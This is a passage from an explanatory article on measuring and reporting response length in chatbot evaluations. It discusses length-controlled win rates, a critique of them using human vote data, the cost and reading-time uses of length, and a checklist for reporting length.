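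Style control is less exposed to this problem because all the models share one weight for length, so the adjustment for a terse model can rely on data from models whose lengths vary more. But that works only if extra length is worth the same for every model. It probably isn't, since 50 more words should help a model less if it has nothing useful left to add than if its responses stopped early.

Before adjusting for length, an evaluator should count how often each system wrote the longer response and how many pairs were nearly equal in length. If hardly any were, it is safer to report the unadjusted win rate with both systems' response lengths and say that length and quality cannot be separated in this data. The evaluator could also create the missing overlap in length by picking prompts at random and asking each system for a longer or shorter response. The instruction may change more than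 the length, but the evaluator, rather than the difficulty of the prompt, would determine which responses are long.

### When the extra words are informative

Even a good length adjustment can hide a real difference in informativeness. Suppose one chatbot answers the earlier pharmacy question with "Six." and another with "It closes at six. Yes, if you bring her ID." Raters will prefer the second response, which is longer because it gives more information. If a system's longer responses regularly win for this reason, φ will be large, and setting the length term to zero will remove part of the system's real advantage.

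Dubois and colleagues treat length as an "undesirable" way to win the judge's approval and describe equal length as a simplifying assumption. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang accept that length may be associated with real quality. They give the example of a question that calls for reasoning, where writing out the steps could make a response both longer and better.

Hu and colleagues go further and regard adjusting for length after the fact as unreliable. Their evidence comes from GPT-4 responses they obtained with different instructions. The table compares the length-controlled win rate with people's votes, first against AlpacaEval's usual references and then against AdapAlpaca's references of similar length.

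| Instruction | Adjusted win rate | People, usual references | People, matched references |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 35.16% | 10.81% | 29.56% |
| Detailed | 54.13% | 61.61% | 56.02% |
| Quality Enhancement | 49.37% | 66.70% | 58.88% |

Hu and colleagues conclude that the adjustment has inherent problems because the first two columns of figures differ by 7 to 24 points. That comparison is unfair because the adjusted win rate is supposed to predict the result at equal length, while people voting on the usual references saw responses of unequal length. The last column is a better test, and the gaps there are 5.6, 1.9 and 9.5 points.

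Even so, the last row supports the objection. People preferred the "Quality Enhancement" responses to references of similar length, by 58.88 per cent to 41.12, but the adjusted win rate shows no advantage. The adjustment seems to have removed some of the effect of quality along with the effect of length, although one prompt and 25 voters are too few to show how often that happens.

The right measure depends on the question. A length-adjusted win rate is a reasonable guide for someone choosing a chatbot for a small screen, who wants to know which system makes better use of limited space. To find out which system tells users more, it is better to count the needed facts directly, because a preference score with the effect of length removed is not a measure of informativeness.

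An evaluator who has claim counts can also add them to the regression, which Dubois and colleagues note can take extra features. The evaluator adds a term for the difference in true and relevant claims, then sets only the length term to zero, so a system keeps the credit for what it told the user. As with the partial correlation, errors in the counts will leave some of that credit in the length term.

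### What length is good for

Average length has several uses that don't involve measuring informativeness. A sudden drop can reveal that a system has started giving mostly dull responses. The plain baseline that Serban and colleagues tested on the Ubuntu help channel wrote less than a quarter as much as people did, which would have been a good reason to read its output. Length is easy to check, but it won't expose a system that repeats one long stock phrase, and it can also drop when a system has merely stopped padding its responses.

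Length also gives a rough estimate of reading time. At 240 words a minute, a 40-word response takes 10 seconds to read and a 200-word response takes 50. Over twelve turns, the longer responses take eight more minutes to read.

For running costs, the relevant length is the number of tokens the system generates, including any reasoning the user never sees. If a provider charged $10 per million output tokens, 150 extra tokens per response would add $1,500 for every million responses. The mean is the right average for this purpose because multiplying it by the number of responses gives the total number of tokens billed.

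Reporting response length helps readers judge a preference result. If one system wins 65 per cent of comparisons and both systems' responses are similarly long across the prompts, length is unlikely to explain the win. If the winner's responses are twice as long, readers know to look for a comparison that matches or adjusts for length.

### How to report length

1. State the unit, and the tokenizer if the unit is tokens. The leaderboard table by Dubois and colleagues gives an average length of 2,049 for the GPT-4 baseline without naming a unit. Hu and colleagues put the same model's responses at 363 words, so the figure is presumably in characters.
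2. Give the median and the range of the middle half of responses. Add the mean if cost matters.
3. Give the length of human responses to the same prompts in the same unit, if there are any. They show what is normal in that setting, though they are not necessarily ideal.
4. List every setting that affects length, such as minimum and maximum lengths, the search method and any instruction to be brief or detailed. Include the share of responses that reached the maximum.
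5. Put a direct measure of information beside the length, even if it covers only a sample. For definite questions, this can be the share of needed facts that each system supplied.

With invented figures, a report might read: "Over 300 prompts, the median response length was 34 words for system A (middle half 22 to 51), 19 for system B (14 to 27), and 17 for people (9 to 28). Neither system had a minimum length or an instruction about length, and no response reached the 200-token maximum. On a random sample of 100 prompts, A supplied 71 per cent of the needed facts and B 74 per cent." A reader could see that A wrote much more than B without supplying more of the needed facts.
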